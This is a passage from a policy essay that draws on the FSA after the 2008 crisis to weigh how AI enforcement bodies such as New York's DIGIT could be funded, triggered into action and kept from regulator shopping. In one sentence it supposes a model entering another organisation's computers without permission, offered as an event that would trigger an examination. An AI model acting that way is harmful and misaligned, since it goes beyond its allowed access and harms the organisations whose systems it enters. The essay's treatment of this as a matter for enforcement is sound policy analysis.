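All this evidence comes from the months after a frightening incident, when strictness was popular. The House of Commons Treasury Committee warned in July 2009 that it was easy for the FSA to promise intrusive supervision while public and political opinion supported it, and that the harder test would come in the next boom. King expected regulators to find strictness easier for about ten years, until banks forgot the crisis. Turner wanted to use the crisis to strengthen institutions so that it would not happen again "in ten to 15 years' time". By July 2009 he was already worried that banks were returning to risky trading faster than he had expected.

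The competitiveness objective returned about 15 years after the worst of the crisis, which fits these predictions fairly well. However, Britain has not repeated the failures of 2007. Interest in AI safety could fade sooner, because the Hugging Face breach apparently injured nobody and did not cost households their savings. A useful test would be whether officials still bring cases in 2028 if the years before then are quiet and profitable.

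#### Designs that protect enforcement

Independent funding protects an enforcer from budget cuts, but not necessarily from political pressure. Financial firms funded the FSA through compulsory fees, so ministers could not cut off its money, yet it still gave in to the political mood. New York's charge on developers should give DIGIT the same limited protection. Because so few developers pay the charge, the state also needs a formula that covers the office's costs if one of them leaves.

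The Treasury Committee favoured giving supervisors some automatic tools, so that they would not have to prove every danger to a bank that disagreed. For example, a rule could make banks build up more capital whenever lending grew quickly. Supervisors could enforce it without arguing that a particular boom would end badly, and a minister who wanted an exception would have to seek it openly.

Since 1991, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act has required US regulators to take specified steps when a bank's capital falls below set levels. This limits their freedom to ignore a failing bank, but in 2008 the measured capital of some banks fell only when it was too late to save them. AI has no measure comparable to a bank's capital ratio, so specific events would have to trigger action. If a model entered another organisation's computers without permission, for instance, the law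 could require DIGIT to open an examination within 14 days and publish its findings within 90. A reluctant official could still write a mild report, but could not ignore the incident.

Having several enforcers gives some protection if one loses interest. Suppose California, New York and the EU each have a 40 percent chance of acting on a serious breach, and decide independently. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. But if the same lobbying or fear of China influences all three, they will tend to hold back together, and the chance will be closer to 40 percent. Each may also wait for another to take on a difficult case.

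Having several enforcers helps little if a company can choose among them. Before the financial crisis, American banks could change regulators by changing their legal form, and in 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. A frontier developer cannot do this under the present AI laws, because all three jurisdictions can act against it at once. A federal law that set minimum requirements and left state laws in place would preserve that arrangement. One that displaced state laws entirely would leave the American public dependent on federal officials, and the president they answer to may not want them to enforce it.
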